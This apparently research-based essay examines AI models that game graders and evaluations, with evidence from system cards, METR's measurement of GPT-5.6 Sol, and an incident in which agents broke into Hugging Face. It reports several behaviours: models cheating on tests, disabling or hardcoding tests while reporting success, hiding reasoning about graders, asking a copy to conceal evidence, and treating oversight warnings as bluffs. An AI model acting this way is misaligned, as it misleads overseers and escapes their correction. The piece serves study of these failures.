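The log test's apparent success is hard to interpret because the metagaming rate counts only what the model wrote down. If a model metagames in a share p of attempts and writes about it in a share v of those, the observed rate is p × v. A rate of 2.7% could mean that o3 had nearly stopped metagaming (p = 0.027, v = 1), or that it metagamed about as often as before and mentioned it one time in twenty (p = 0.54, v = 0.05). It falsified far fewer logs in either case, but only the first would be a reason to expect the same honesty when it thinks nobody is checking.

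Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. In samples of real traffic, OpenAI flagged it and confirmed it by hand in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, its coding tool, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns with the public. The two rates come from different models, and the first counts conversations while the second counts turns. If a conversation had ten turns, each with an independent 0.03% chance of metagaming, about 0.3% of conversations would contain some. Both rates are far below those in tests, though they are probably underestimates because they leave out metagaming that the filter missed or that the models did not write down.

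One critic objects that the definition of metagaming depends on what the person who wrote the task intended. Thinking about tests is part of the job if a programmer asks for a function that will pass them, but it may count as metagaming if he asks for the function without mentioning the tests, and the model can infer his intent only from his words. A researcher who worked on the study accepted that the concept is loose, but pointed to clear cases, such as a model that decides against cheating because a monitor may be running. That is a fair defence of the trend, but a weaker defence of any exact percentage.

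### Graders in the Claude system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes how the company tested the model. It calls the model's speculation about graders the most concerning trend in training. According to *41 days*, a newsletter issue, the model increasingly reasoned about evaluation even when nobody had mentioned it, and in about 5% of training episodes it reasoned about graders without putting this into words. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* adds that Anthropic sees such reasoning as a sign that the model may prefer looking successful to being successful.

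The same model was unusually frank about its work. It was about a quarter as likely as Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned, and when it had to summarise a coding session that contained flaws, it pointed them out 96.3% of the time. Training may have made it more honest, or may have taught it that graders reward admitting flaws. A user would see a difference between the two only when the model thinks nobody is grading it.

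A frontier model can often tell real use from a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Opus 4.8 could distinguish real records of use from synthetic recreations of the same tasks 79% of the time, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. (Guessing would be right half the time if the two were equally common.) But being able to tell the difference when asked is not the same as raising the question unprompted. In o3, the ability did not improve significantly during the part of training when unprompted remarks about alignment tests became ten times as common.

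Anthropic did not think these findings made its models dangerous. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the card, quotes the card's assessment that alignment risk was very low, though higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also rates the risk for Claude Fable 5, a more capable model, as very low.

Fable 5's card includes an experiment on the stock phrases and mannerisms that many users dislike. By one user's account, researchers altered the model's internal activity in a way that seemed to make it give less weight to an AI judge's preferences, and the mannerisms became less common. This suggests that the model learned them because judges rewarded them in training. The user acknowledges that the model may instead merely associate such phrases with AIs that try to please judges.

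### When cheating changes the measurement

Evaluators can record cheating without guessing at a model's motives, and enough cheating can make a measurement of ability unreliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

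| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks, while 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

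An invented example shows how the same results can give such different answers. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator excludes those four attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Based on these tasks alone, its time horizon would be below, exactly or above 20 hours, respectively.

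None of these methods shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would otherwise have failed, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of METR's most informative long tasks. METR says none of its three figures is robust, and it relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

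The high rate of cheating doesn't establish a motive either, since a model can exploit a bug out of habit, and METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often models cheat. Better evidence comes from an incident the following month, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Reward-seeking predicts this interest in the scorer, but a fixed habit of cheating doesn't. However, the three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent only six days at OpenAI, while the company's own investigation was still underway. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the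 investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

METR found Sol's misconduct partly reassuring because it was easy to see. OpenAI had avoided training against the model's written reasoning, which might have taught it to conceal its intentions. The company also monitored its internal use and told METR about incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR argues that if OpenAI can catch this, it would probably catch worse. By the same reasoning, a future model that seemed much better behaved might worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of misconduct is therefore reassuring only if separate evidence shows that the monitoring still works.

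### Graded tasks and ordinary work

If Sol cheated on everyday work as often as it did on METR's tasks, it would be nearly useless, yet many people pay for it and rely on it. One writer who uses it almost every day argues that it can't be an unconditional reward-seeker, a system that treats every request as a graded task and does whatever it thinks will score best. The writer often discusses software design with Sol. These conversations have no answer key, and Sol doesn't look for one. When the writer asks for code, Sol writes it, and if anything tends to follow instructions too literally.

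The writer suggests that models pursue reward mainly when a task looks like a graded one. Similarly, someone who worked out how her school exams were marked doesn't spend her career trying to work out how her manager grades her. Models seem to distinguish tests from real use. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that a method for translating Claude's internal activity into English detected the thought that it was being evaluated on 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real traffic.

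Thoughts about automated grading may also affect a model's behaviour. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes an experiment that pushed a model's internal activity towards or away from the idea of automated grading. Pushing towards it made the model less aligned, but coding performance did not differ significantly between the two directions. On another test, a strong push away made the model chattier and less willing to commit to an answer. If these results hold for other models, developers might remove some misbehaviour without losing much coding skill.

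The writer thinks most of the problems in everyday use are reflexes left over from training. Fable can explain accurately why one of its mannerisms irritates a particular user, and then repeat it. A model trying to please that user would stop, so the mannerism is more like the CoinRun agent's habit of running right.

Other users see more cheating. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three who investigated the Hugging Face incident, finds that current models oversell their work and cut corners. He mostly gives them very difficult tasks and lets them run alone for long periods, and he expects fewer problems where people work closely with the model. Another user told a model to keep working until a few hundred tests passed, and returned hours later to find that it had reported success. The model had disabled 15 tests as impossible and written the expected answers into the code for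 10 others.

One explanation is that whether a model cheats depends on how closely a person supervises the work. The effect of supervision is hard to separate from the effect of the work looking graded, because training tasks with automatic graders are mostly long runs that nobody watches. Another explanation is that models cheat as a last resort when honest attempts fail. Researchers could compare these explanations by giving a model the same tasks, some easy and some too hard for it, with and without a visible score and with and without frequent check-ins.

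The writer has informally tried part of this. When a model received scores from an AI judge, it fixated on the number and produced solutions that met the criteria but weren't what the writer wanted. When the writer instead presented the same criteria as a description of what they wanted, the model's solutions were much better. These are one person's impressions, but the effect would be easy to test.

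A further objection is that good everyday work may come from graded training. Developers can have AI graders mark software design against detailed criteria, and if the criteria are broad and hard to guess, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants. A tendency to seek high scores could then produce both the help and the cheating. The writer accepts that models adapt to what they think graders want in some settings, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much everyday work resembles those settings.

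### Researchers who became more confident

Some researchers came to think that alignment was easier than they had feared. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate in January 2026 of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. A month earlier, Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks that pretraining on human text gives models a fairly good understanding of human values, and that developers can learn from repeated failures because no single new model will be able to take over.

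Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, also thinks developers can gradually strengthen their safeguards as models improve. But he describes the work so far as alignment "on easy mode", because today's models are not really superhuman. Greenblatt expects many methods to stop working once models are far more capable than people. Computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible, but that companies won't build it without regulation because their systems need to become millions of times safer.

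Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso made these decisions before the Hugging Face incident. The incident is evidence against the view that present training already keeps models within bounds. It fits Garriga-Alonso's argument in one respect, because people discovered the failure while they could still study and correct it. Whether people will keep discovering failures in time depends on whether more capable models also misbehave where people can see it.

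### What observation leaves open

A model's written reasoning may include reasons that didn't influence its action, or leave out ones that did. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and a translation of its internal activity suggested that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. Anthropic produces these translations by training Claude to explain its own activity, but nobody has a correct explanation to check them against.

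A complete record of a model's thoughts about graders might not show whether it wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and questioning the model may not help. Before its safety training, o3 often reasoned at length about what its testers wanted it to think their goals were. In one informal test, the instructions warned that people would review its reasoning if it followed a hint about scoring instead of doing as it was told. o3 sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff and followed the hint.

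Published cases are also a selected sample. People write up the agents that broke into a company but seldom the thousands of runs in which nothing happened. Favourable impressions are biased too, because satisfied users may never have looked for cheating and may have learned to give the model only the tasks it does well. Samples of ordinary traffic, such as OpenAI's, largely avoid these biases, but they depend on a filter that can recognise the behaviour.

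Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell the models. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what METR published. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic had conflicting results on whether Opus 4.8 said more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and the company favoured the less flattering result, that the model did. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic still underestimated the model's awareness of tests. It adds that the evaluators were largely models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

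METR wants outside researchers to have enough access to investigate the causes of a model's behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Researchers would run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, and search the training data to see how often similar incidents occurred. For a more thorough investigation, they would remove parts of the training data to find out how those parts had affected the behaviour.
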